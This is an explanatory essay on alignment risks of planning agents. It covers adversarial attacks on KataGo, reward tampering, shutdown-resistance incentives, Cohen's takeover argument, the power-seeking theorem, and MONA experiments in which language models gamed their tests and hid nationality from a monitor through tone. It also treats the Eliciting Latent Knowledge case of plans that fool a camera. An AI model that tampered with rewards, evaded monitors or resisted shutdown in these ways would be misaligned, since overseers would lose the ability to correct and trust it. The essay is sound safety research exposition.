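Go gives a cleaner test of a value function, because a program given the rules can't mispredict the result of a move. KataGo is a superhuman open-source program that, like AlphaZero, combines tree search with a network. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained to beat it. The opponent gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring because KataGo doesn't detect the danger. The opponent could win even when KataGo used 10 million search steps per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

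Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, report that the opponent won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, although amateurs can beat the opponent. They also studied three defences, training a new attacker against each defended program, which used 65,536 search steps per move.

| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice from positions containing rings | 56% |
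| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 42% |
| A different type of network | 78% |

Practising from ring positions had made KataGo immune to the original attacker, but the new attacker used a larger, longer ring. The attacker that won 42% of its games needed 26% as much computation as the program it was attacking. Another attacker used less than 5% as much and beat the same program 81% of the time when the program searched 512 steps, but only 4% of the time when the program searched 4,096. More search therefore made the program harder to beat, but it didn't stop every attack.

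KataGo's network is extremely good on average but badly wrong about a few positions, which is the kind of error Demski wanted to rule out. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes these errors, because a program that plays only against itself may rarely explore such positions. This isn't goal misgeneralisation in the CoinRun sense, since KataGo's goal is still to win.

An opponent had to look for KataGo's weakness to find it. A planner can similarly find errors in its own value function when it searches for plans with high scores. However, Tseng and colleagues found that any fixed attack was easy to defend against, so they think training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect against new ones. Go programs can safely lose millions of games to build that collection.

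### LeCun's fixed cost

LeCun believes his proposed agent would be controllable because it can't change its intrinsic cost, a built-in measure of "discomfort". This cost might be high when a robot is holding a dangerous tool, and low when people near it are happy or praise it. He has also proposed guardrail objectives, which are additional costs meant to rule out unsafe plans. Designers would steer the agent by choosing these costs.

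Byrnes replies that nobody knows how to write a cost that would make such an agent care about people. LeCun's proposal covers this in only a few phrases, so Byrnes filled in the details. In his version, people watch the robot's video and rate how happy those around it seem and whether they are praising it. A network learns to predict these ratings and then becomes a fixed part of the cost. The agent might get a perfect score by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they praised it for giving them more. Or it might discover that video with certain strange textures scores even better, and make such videos to watch.

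Freezing the network stops the agent from changing its cost, but both of Byrnes's gaps remain. The ratings may still be wrong in situations the raters never saw, and the trainable critic, the agent's version of a value function, still has to predict the cost of plans nobody has tried.

LeCun may have a better cost function in mind than the one Byrnes criticises, but his published outline doesn't specify one. V-JEPA 2-AC avoids the problem by using a photograph as its goal. This works for moving a cup, but no photograph can specify that a robot should treat people well.

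AI safety researcher Roman Leventov has suggested adding a language model to LeCun's design to compare and criticise plans using textbooks on subjects such as ethics and science. The agent's actor would then train on the results. Designers would have to trust the language model's judgement instead of writing kindness as code. The agent could also drift from these training examples if it kept searching for plans with a lower cost.

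### Should an agent aim for a high evaluation?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that it is a mistake to build an agent that aims to find plans an evaluator rates highly, because such an agent benefits from finding the evaluator's mistakes. Turner compares a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about whether his mother thinks he is working hard. The second child can succeed by fooling her, and making her harder to fool doesn't change what he wants. Turner concludes that designers should train agents to care about the intended outcome itself.

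Whether this applies to a model-based agent depends on how one views the value function. In the discussion of *My AGI Threat Model*, Byrnes treats the value function as the agent's own preferences, and rewards as occasional edits to them. On this view, an agent that values honesty rejects a plan because it involves deception, and doesn't want to trick its own value function.

Because of the optimiser's curse, a planner can exploit mistakes without wanting to. Byrnes argues that a clever solution and a loophole can look the same to the agent, because both are unexpected ways to get a high score. If designers want an agent that finds solutions they wouldn't have thought of, they can't easily stop it from finding loopholes too.

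A commenter on one of Byrnes's later essays is more hopeful. The commenter argues that agents that work in the real world will need ways to avoid exploiting errors in their world models and value functions, and that the same methods might make it possible to give them robust social goals. This is plausible for plans that fail to bring the expected reward, but less convincing for a plan that succeeds by deceiving people, because the agent gets the reward it expected and has nothing to correct.

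### Will the good behaviour of language models carry over?

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) argues that a model-based agent will by default lie or cheat whenever that leads to an outcome it values more. This seems strange to many people because language models mostly follow instructions sensibly. He argues that they behave well because they imitate people, most of whom aren't ruthless.

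*Foom & Doom 2* illustrates the difference with a man called Ahmed who is queuing for ice cream. By watching him, an agent with no social instincts learns that people who queue get ice cream, but it doesn't learn to care about Ahmed or to want to follow the rules. Most people do care about such things, which Byrnes attributes to innate rewards that no one yet knows how to write for an AI.

To show how much language models depend on imitation, he makes up figures for the chance that a model writes a correct answer to a difficult mathematical problem. The chance is 1 in 10⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after learning from human text, and 30% after reinforcement learning. Measured in factors of ten, learning from human text provides about 95% of the improvement. Measured in percentage points, though, reinforcement learning provides nearly all of it, because it takes the model from almost always failing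 to often succeeding.

Byrnes thinks developers will have to move away from imitation to reach superintelligence, either by replacing language models with a different design or by letting reinforcement learning dominate their training. He expects both routes to produce ruthless AI unless someone finds a new way to prevent it. He sees an early sign in reports from heavy users that models with more reinforcement learning lie and cheat more than earlier ones. These reports are weak evidence, partly because some early training tasks accidentally rewarded cheating, and developers can fix those tasks.

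One reader of the essay objected that developers could keep training a model's character while it learns, so that its good values never fade. People also interpret new experiences through their existing values, and an AI might do the same. The reader gives continued training a more than 50% chance of working. Byrnes replies that an AI inventing whole new fields would need some objective standard for deciding which ideas to keep. He argues that after enough learning from that standard, the influence of human text would become negligible. His argument is strongest for an AI that learns for the equivalent of centuries without human input, and weaker for one that people continue to correct.

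Another reader points out that evolution produced humans who plan well enough to build a civilisation, yet most aren't sociopaths, perhaps because people are good at spotting false friends. The reader suggests that developers could create similar pressure by having equally capable AIs check each other's behaviour and by looking inside them for signs of deception. Byrnes answers that evolution shaped the human reward function itself, whereas programmers usually write an AI's reward function directly. He also thinks a capable AI could easily keep up a false front, and that punishing it for suspicious thoughts would teach it to hide them. But he accepts that the human example suggests a solution probably exists.

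Byrnes says he would definitely be confused if a company trained a system by reinforcement learning alone, without human text, and the system turned out not to be ruthless. MuZero and Dreamer 3 learned this way, but deceiving people would not have helped them in Go or Minecraft.

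## Would a planning agent tamper with its reward or resist being shut down?

The CoinRun agent learned to pursue the wrong thing. An agent that understands how its reward reaches it could instead change the reward function or its signal to collect reward without doing the task, which is called reward tampering. Whether a planner would do this depends mainly on what it uses to score the futures it imagines, and whether it would resist shutdown depends largely on how far into the future those scores extend. Theorists have analysed both questions for idealised agents, but there is little experimental evidence.

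### What scores the imagined future

Suppose a sensor measures a robot's work, and the robot receives a reward of 1 for each step of honest work. It could instead spend one step altering the sensor, which would then read 10 at every later step even if the robot did nothing. The robot's planner looks ten steps ahead and does not discount later rewards.

| What the planner uses as the score | Work for ten steps | Alter the sensor, then do nothing | Choice |
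|---|---|---|---|
| The reward signal it expects to receive | 10 | 90 | Tamper |
| Its present reward function, applied to the work it expects to do | 10 | 0 | Work |
| A learned value function | About 10 | Could be anything | Depends on what it learned |

All of these planners could share one world model and predict exactly the same events. They differ only in how they score them.

A planner with a learned value function is the hardest to predict. As long as the robot leaves the sensor alone, the reading always matches the amount of work done, so "finished work is good" and "a high reading is good" fit the robot's experience equally well. A reward model is ambiguous in the same way because it learns from the same signals. A planner with a reward model will tamper only if the model predicts a reward of 10 when the sensor has been altered. If the robot ever alters the sensor by accident during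 training, it will learn from the signal of 10 to do so again.

In this example, Demski's idea of adding up predicted rewards instead of relying on the value function could turn an honest robot into one that tampers. If the value function holds the robot's own preferences, as Byrnes argues, the robot could know that altering the sensor would produce a signal of 10 and still not want to alter it, much as a person can refuse a drug they expect to enjoy.

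### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied four agents modelled on AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent. They gave each one a "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent replace its observations with anything it chooses.

The reinforcement learning agent uses the box to set its reward to the maximum, which is 1. It may not be sure that the box exists, so let P be the probability it gives to that, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), because the agent can never earn more than 1. The agent therefore uses the box by the time

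P > 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.5, the agent uses the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. An agent that already earns nearly the maximum needs to be nearly certain.

A goal-seeking agent uses the box to show itself the observations it would see on reaching its goal, if that is quicker than actually reaching it. A prediction-seeking agent uses the box to feed itself a sequence of observations that is easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. This doesn't make it useful or safe, since it has no reason to help people, only to study them.

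Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's own program. The reinforcement learning agent now gets full reward only as long as nothing replaces its program. In a simplified case, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is survival. An agent that has taken control of its reward therefore still has a reason to care about the outside world, where someone might switch it off. Ring and Orseau argue for most of these results rather than formally proving them, and they assume agents with unlimited computing power.

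### Agents that learn what to value

In the same year, Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that considers many possible utility functions (rules for scoring outcomes) rather than maximising a fixed reward. It gives each function a probability and updates these probabilities from what it observes. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that the agent scores each possible future using the probabilities it would hold if that future came about, and illustrates this with a drone that can deliver a sandwich to a person's home or workplace.

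A sensor reading no longer counts as success in itself, which removes the simplest reason to tamper. But the agent may still gain by influencing what it learns. Suppose a message will tell the drone where to go, and a correct delivery is worth 10 at home but only 6 at work. If the drone treats every message as correct, it earns more by getting the customer to write "home", even if the customer would rather eat at work. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) analyzes when this kind of problem arises and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

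### Keeping the present reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to check agent designs for such incentives. The method uses a causal influence diagram, which marks the agent's decisions and the quantity it maximises, with arrows showing what can affect what. The agent can have an incentive to change something for the sake of reward only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to the quantity it maximises. The existence of such a path doesn't prove that the agent has the incentive.

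Their main example is a small grid world where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the reward function is corrected. The agent can also walk onto two switches that change the reward for rocks and for diamonds.

| Agent | What the best version of it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises the signal it will receive | Sets the switches to reward both, then collects rocks and diamonds |
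| Uses its present reward function, and plans for how a later change would affect its behaviour | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| Uses its present reward function, and plans as if that function would guide all its later actions | Leaves the switches alone, doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
| Tries to learn what the user wants | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then does what it has learned |

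In current-reward optimisation, an agent scores every imagined state with its present reward function, so it gains nothing from a future in which a changed function gives out higher numbers. But such an agent can still be hard to correct. The rock collector predicts that if the user changes its reward function, it will later stop collecting rocks and may even remove them to make room for diamonds. Its present reward function gives that future a lower score, so it stays away from the user.

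The agent that plans as if nothing will change doesn't foresee this loss, so it has no reason to prevent the correction. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally work this way. But such an agent also won't protect its reward function from accidents. The agent that tries to learn what the user wants can plan for corrections in advance, but it might seek information by harmful means, such as forcibly interrogating the user. Its designers must also specify how people's words and actions relate to their wishes.

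These results depend on assumptions that could fail in practice. One is that the reward function is private and affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the reward function, the agent might change it to persuade them that it will cooperate.

### Faking what the reward function sees

Even an agent that never touches its reward function can feed it false information. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. Current-reward optimisation doesn't prevent this if the reward function takes a sensor reading as input. In the robot example, the current reward function has to score the predicted work, because the planner will tamper if the function scores the predicted reading.

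V-JEPA 2-AC, which controls a robot arm, could in principle achieve a good score by tampering with its camera's view instead of doing its task. It scores a plan by comparing the camera view it predicts with a photograph of the goal. If the task is to move a cup, holding a copy of that photograph in front of the camera would score as highly as moving the cup. The arm has no copy and the model plans only centimetres ahead, so this is harmless for now.

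Bill Hibbard's solution is to base reward on what the agent believes about the world. A robot that knows it has altered its sensor also knows that it hasn't done its task. But the reward function must then be able to interpret the agent's beliefs, and further training can change how the agent represents them. For example, a world model might store a 90% chance that a door is open and a 10% chance that it is shut as (0.9, 0.1), then store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9) after retraining. If the reward function was designed to reward open doors and still used the first number, it would now reward shut ones. An agent that foresaw this might try to keep its world model from changing. Everitt and colleagues show how to remove that incentive by having the agent plan as if its present model would guide all its later actions.

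Hibbard's method also needs an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that an agent with an inaccurate model will have simpler problems first. For example, it may mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself while trying to dry its hair.

### Cohen's six assumptions

In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably take control of its reward, with catastrophic results. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument using an imaginary magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward.

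Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. Its reward could be the number on the box, or it could be the number the camera sees. The agent could find out which by putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. It would then receive a 1 and learn that its reward depends only on what the camera sees.

The first assumption is that the agent can think of such hypotheses at least as well as a person can. This is reasonable for an agent that has to work out what counts as success in many new tasks, but an agent with one narrow task may never need to do so. The second is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. Cohen has designed an agent to violate this assumption, but expects ordinary progress in the field to produce agents that satisfy it.

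The agent must also find the camera hypothesis reasonably plausible from the start. Cohen thinks a chess program would not, because "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on planet Earth that scores chess games. The program would have no reason to investigate the more complicated theory. An agent that must understand cameras and computers to do its work already has most of what it needs to form the camera hypothesis.

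The fourth assumption is that the agent gives up little by testing compared with what it could gain. Suppose the robot with the sensor thinks there is a 1% chance that altering it would raise its reward from 1 to 10 a step, and trying this takes one step away from its work. The test is worthwhile if at least 13 steps remain, counting the test itself. If the robot thinks the chance is one in a billion, more than 100 million steps must remain. So designers could prevent the test by making the camera hypothesis seem very unlikely to the agent or by making the agent care only about the near future.

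One of the interviewers suggested covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those readings don't count. Cohen replied that the correction would need its own signal, such as a button. The hypothesis that reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button would then also fit the evidence. Enough such corrections might make the camera hypothesis so complicated that the agent dismissed it, and Cohen would like researchers to find out whether that could work.

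The last two assumptions are that an agent with enough possible actions probably has some way to take control of the world, and that a much more capable agent will beat a less capable one in any contest it is possible to win. Together, they make the agent's strange behavior disastrous. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that glues a photograph of a smiling person over its camera, then removes anyone who might take it down. The agent can always use more energy to make the camera a little safer, for example from a comet, so it leaves none for growing food.

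These assumptions have the least evidence. One interviewer objected that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agreed that a takeover would be hard, but doubted that rival AIs would protect us, because they could cooperate to secure all their rewards with little loss to any of them.

Cohen also thinks that an agent too weak to take over would have little reason to tamper openly, because people would notice and switch it off. That makes the argument hard to test, because a weak agent that behaves well may have good values or may just lack a better option.

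### Do trained agents pursue reward at all?

Alex Turner objects that trained agents do not pursue reward. Reward changes an agent during training, but the agent will not necessarily come to want it. In a comparison from the interview, a breeder mates the best-performing dog from each litter. After many generations the dogs perform very well, but none of them knows about the selection.

Cohen replies with the example of an agent that must play a long series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about what it should do, and it could interfere with that observation. He also doubts that an agent could become far better than any person at getting reward without trying to get it. He thinks saying that a chess program "wants to win" is the same as saying it is certain that reward comes from winning, and under either description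 designers need to know what makes it certain.

The agent's structure settles part of this dispute. Dreamer 4's policy receives no reward while it plays, and the CoinRun agent's policy ran past the end wall that its value function rated highly. Turner's point fits both agents, but it fits TD-MPC2 less well because that agent's planner explicitly adds up predicted rewards before every action. Even TD-MPC2's predictions come from a model trained on honest behaviour, so what its planner pursues still depends on what the model predicts in situations outside its training data.

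### When shutdown costs the agent something

An agent doesn't need to fear death to resist shutdown. Suppose it earns 1 at every step, its operators will shut it down just before the sixth step, and it can prevent this now at a cost of 2. The reward it would lose is worth

γ⁵ + γ⁶ + γ⁷ + … = γ⁵ / (1 − γ)

At a discount factor of 0.5, the lost reward is worth 0.06, so the agent accepts shutdown. At 0.9, it is worth 5.9, and the agent gains 3.9 by resisting. Accepting and resisting are equally good at a discount factor of about 0.82. At 0.997, which Dreamer uses, the lost reward is worth 328.

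This calculation assumes that the agent knows shutdown is coming, knows it can do something about it, and expects more positive reward if it stays on. If every step gave it a reward of −1, it would prefer to be shut down. And if its reward function scored the state of the world, it would lose nothing by being off once the job was finished, unless it expected someone to undo its work.

One response is to change the reward so that the agent is indifferent to being shut down. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes a family of such methods, which are meant to work however capable the agent becomes. In the example with a discount factor of 0.9, designers could give the agent a reward of 10 at the moment of shutdown, equal to the reward it would have earned from then on. Giving up 2 to prevent shutdown would then gain it nothing. The amount has to be right, because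 with a reward of 15 the agent would give up as much as about 3 to make sure that someone shut it down. An indifferent agent also has no reason to keep its off switch in working order.

Another response is to have the agent plan as if it will always keep running, which is also what made the diamond collector safe. Such an agent expects no loss from being shut down, so it has no reason to prevent it. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong did this with algorithms that ignore how an interruption will affect the agent's later behaviour.

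### The power-seeking theorem

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will use many of the same means, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued for it informally, while sceptics such as LeCun have said that fears of such behaviour come from treating machines like people. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove a version of it mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

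They define an agent's power in a state s as its ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The average is over many possible reward functions. V*(s) is the highest value the agent could achieve from s under a given reward function. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the total into a reward per step.

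Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, with an average reward of 0.5, so its power is 0.5. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 0.67, the average of the higher of two random numbers. With nine states to choose from, its power is 0.9.

The main theorem concerns agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. It implies that for most reward functions, the best policy avoids ending up permanently in a given state, such as shutdown, when the agent could stay in at least two others instead. "Most" here means that for any reward function, more of the ways to rearrange its rewards among the states favour the larger set of final states than favour the single one.

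Suppose an agent can end up shut down or in either of two other states, and the rewards are 5, 3 and 1. Shutdown gets the 5 in only two of the six ways to assign them, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other four. With 99 other states and all rewards different, it would accept shutdown in only one assignment out of 100. In Pac-Man, where the player can reach thousands of final arrangements by staying alive, most reward functions make it best to avoid dying immediately, even those unrelated to the game's usual score.

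The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't apply directly to real agents. The theorem assumes an optimal policy in a finite environment that the agent can fully observe. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends part of the theory to nearly optimal policies, but trained agents in complicated environments may not be close to optimal either. The theorem also covers only where an agent ends up, and in some environments gaining power along the way is a detour for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet understand when seeking power in their sense would take power away from others.

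A bigger problem is that the theorem counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, but designers don't pick reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but answer that it may still be hard to write a reward function that avoids the behavior the theorem describes. Turner's later objection is also a reason not to use the theorem to predict what trained agents will do. If training doesn't make agents pursue reward, we can't directly infer what most trained agents will pursue from facts about most reward functions.

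A designer can therefore learn more about a particular agent from the simple calculation with a discount factor. A common design rewards an agent for working and gives it no reward after shutdown. The incentive to resist shutdown follows from that one reward function, so the designer doesn't need to count any others.

### Making the agent short-sighted

Both tampering and resistance to shutdown pay off later, so an agent that cares only about its next reward has little reason for either. It would also be useless for most long tasks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to get around this by letting an overseer supply the foresight. MONA stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". In each state s, the agent learns to pick the action a that maximises

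r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward and A is the approval, the overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later on. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add the rewards that actually follow.

In the sensor example, altering the sensor earns no immediate reward. If the overseer sees no point in the action and gives it an approval of 0, the agent does better by working honestly, which scores 1. The overseer doesn't need to recognise the action as tampering. Farquhar and colleagues used a causal influence diagram to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to get, for example by misleading the overseer.

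They tested this in three settings, and only one used an explicit planner.

| Task | Agent | With ordinary reinforcement learning | With MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then the program | Language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash), no separate planner | Writes tests that are easy to pass | Writes better programs |
| Summarise a loan application, then decide on it | Language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash), no separate planner | Hides the applicant's nationality in the summary | Ignores nationality |
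| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Explicit planner that knows the rules of a grid world | Blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes | Pushes in one box |

In the programming task, the language model's tests had to be correct but didn't have to be thorough. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass. It got a higher measured reward than the model trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests. The setting is less natural because the researchers told the model to start out as a bad programmer, since it was otherwise too good at the task to show much improvement.

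In the loan task's data, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it in the summary. The model made its decision from the summary alone. After ordinary training, it had learned to convey nationality through tone. It wrote that a Welsh teacher had a very low debt-to-income ratio, but when the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it warned that the same income left very little to spare. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without using nationality.

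The monitor may not have taught the model to hide what it was doing. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still kept nationality out of the text and hid it in the tone. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

The grid world's agent is the closest of the three to a model-based agent, although it was given the rules instead of learning them and computed its values with the Bellman equation. The camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so blocking it lets the agent score twice. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With accurate approval, an agent that looked one step ahead did the task properly, while one that looked far enough ahead blocked the camera. When they made the approval less accurate, the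 agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, but some horizons still let it succeed without cheating.

Approval has to reflect what the overseer expects to happen rather than what did happen. In another version of the loan task, the approval came from letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision and checking the result. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to the copy, and the cheating returned.

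MONA doesn't stop cheating that takes only one step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers to the tests. It also keeps agents from learning strategies that are good for reasons no overseer can see. An agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to experts. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems, where they think closer monitoring is enough.

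None of these experiments involved shutdown. In theory, a MONA agent should have no reason to give up anything now for rewards after the sixth step, unless its overseer approves of resisting shutdown. But the method only removes an incentive from training. A language model could still resist because of something it learned earlier, such as a character that values its own survival.

### Barring long-term planners

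In a 2022 article republished by Startup Daily, Cohen and Hutter use their argument to suggest banning agents that plan over the long term, with extensive computation, in environments that include people. In 2024, Cohen and other colleagues proposed barring developers from building long-term planners above a certain level of capability. Testing such agents instead may not be safe. An agent that expects people to switch it off for misbehaving has a reason to behave well until they can no longer do so, and a test that gave it a real chance to take control would itself be dangerous.

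The scope of such a ban would be hard to define. A rule against searching far ahead would miss Dreamer 4, which does not search when it acts. A rule against training on distant rewards would cover Dreamer 4, but it could also cover language models that learn long tasks by reinforcement learning. In 2022, Cohen and Hutter hoped that the groups working on advanced reinforcement learning were few enough that they might agree to take a safer direction. The developers of the leading language models now all use reinforcement learning, so a broad ban would affect the industry's main products.

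## Can people read what the world model predicts and what the planner intends?

If testing a powerful planner could be dangerous, people will want to read its plan before it acts. An explicit planner produces a sequence of actions, the latent states it should lead to, and a score, but the latent states are hard to turn into something a person can understand. Researchers have decoded pictures from MuZero's latent states and taught grandmasters some of AlphaZero's chess ideas. But nobody yet has a reliable way to tell whether a plan looks good only because it tampers with the camera, even when the model's prediction depends on the tampering.

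### Decoding MuZero's search

Dreamer can turn every latent state in a rollout into an image, but a value-equivalent model like MuZero's doesn't have to retain the information that would make this possible. *TACIT* (2026) describes a maze-solving network that works on images throughout. It presents the choice between latent states and images as a trade-off, because latent states may be more efficient but people can look at images directly.

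Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, added a decoder to MuZero and trained the two together on small-board Go, Gomoku (a game of getting five stones in a row) and three Atari games. MuZero played about as well with the decoder as without it. In the board games, the pictures decoded from its predictions stayed accurate for the first few steps but were blurry by the twentieth. In the Atari games, the pictures were worse, especially for small moving objects, and deteriorated badly beyond five steps, the length of the rollouts MuZero trains on.

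Guei and colleagues also decoded the positions in a search tree from Gomoku. MuZero doesn't check the rules inside its search, so the tree included illegal moves, such as placing a stone on an occupied point or continuing after someone had won. The decoded images were clear for legal positions and blurred for illegal ones. A blurred image may therefore be a sign that the search has reached a position unlike those the model was trained on.

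MuZero can still choose good moves when its predictions deep in the search are wrong, because it averages many value estimates. In Go, some estimates were too high and others too low, so much of the error cancelled out. In Pong, the errors tended to go in the same direction, so averaging made little difference, though the errors stayed bounded. Averaging did not stop play in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man from getting worse once the search reached thousands of simulations. One line of the search can therefore look wrong to someone reading the plan even when the decision is sound.

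The pictures can also leave out things the agent relies on. In Breakout, the decoder failed to draw the ball even in the current frame, yet the agent averaged 359 points a game, which would be almost impossible without tracking the ball. The latent state must therefore have held information about the ball. The ball covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out adds very little to the decoder's error. The latent states of an ordinary MuZero, trained without a decoder, might be even harder to turn into pictures.

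### Accurate readings of inaccurate predictions

Probes can be used to extract a particular fact from a world model without drawing the whole scene. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) tested two world models that predict images, IRIS and DIAMOND, on Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, linear probes had R² scores of 0.85 and 0.81 for the ball's horizontal position, but only 0.58 and 0.57 for its height. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Similar probes on the raw pixels failed completely, so much of the processing needed to locate the ball had happened inside the models.

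Zhang also shifted IRIS's internal state in the direction a probe had found, and larger shifts changed the model's predictions more. This is weak evidence that the model uses that direction to represent the ball, because a large enough shift in almost any direction might change the predictions.

Even a perfect probe of the present says little about the model's forecasts. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, showed this by planning with an exact simulator of a pole on a cart and adding noise to its predictions. Probes still read each state perfectly, but the planner earned less reward. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore propose a separate measure, latent rollout consistency:

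LRC(H) = R²(latent state inferred at step H, latent state predicted for step H)

The model predicts H steps ahead from the start, given the actions the agent will take. The measure compares this prediction with the latent state the encoder infers from what really happened.

One study tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, a model that learns without rewards, on three simple control tasks. When they learned from images, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even though their predictions became inaccurate within a few steps. The researchers then removed TD-MPC2's policy, value function and reward model and planned with its latent predictions alone. On two of the tasks, the versions trained on images did much worse, so the removed parts had been compensating for a poor world model. In a TD-MPC2 agent trained on 30 tasks, the reward earned on a task also did not correlate with the consistency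 of the agent's predictions.

The tasks were deliberately easy, and larger models may predict better. But these results suggest that an agent built from separate parts can perform well even if its rollouts aren't worth reading. Its success may depend mostly on its value function, which outputs a number with no explanation.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A person may see every position a planner predicts and still not understand why it prefers one. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract such reasons from AlphaZero and teach them to chess grandmasters. AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules, so a grandmaster can play out any line in its search on a board. MuZero predicts latent states, which people can't directly read as board positions.

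The method compares the line of play AlphaZero prefers with lines it considered and rejected. It looks for a direction v in the network's latent space that satisfies

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ is the latent state on the preferred line and z⁻ is the one on a rejected line. The product v · z measures how strongly a concept is present, so the preferred line must always contain at least as much of it. (For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed.) Among the directions that fit, the method chooses one that uses few of the network's numbers.

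Many of these directions represented ideas people already knew, or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues removed the 97.6% that they couldn't teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games didn't express them better than human games did.

Four grandmasters solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

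| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated it to the same square. The advanced pawn weakened the opponent's position enough for White to give up its queen several moves later and still come out ahead. The grandmaster called the idea clever after seeing the calculations. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on this concept before studying and two of four afterwards.

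Each percentage comes from only 12 to 16 puzzles. No comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero games, so the players may have improved because they learned AlphaZero's general style rather than particular concepts, or because the later puzzles were easier. Still, the study suggests that people can learn some of a superhuman planner's knowledge, at least when they are the world's best players and the game has fixed rules and a rich vocabulary.

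### A plan that fools the camera

In chess, the whole position is visible. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a harder case, in which an AI operates a vault that protects a diamond. Its world model takes a camera's view of the vault and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. People rate some of these predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and a planner searches for the actions whose predicted video the second model rates highest.

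Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge a plan by the video the model predicts for it. One plan might stop a thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, and both videos would look perfect. Extra cameras would help for a while, but the planner would then search for plans that fool all of them.

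To predict what a blocked camera will show, the model must somehow represent that something is blocking it, so its internal state contains some information about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that reads this internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer.

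Two very different reporters would pass that training. The direct translator reports the information in the model, while the human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
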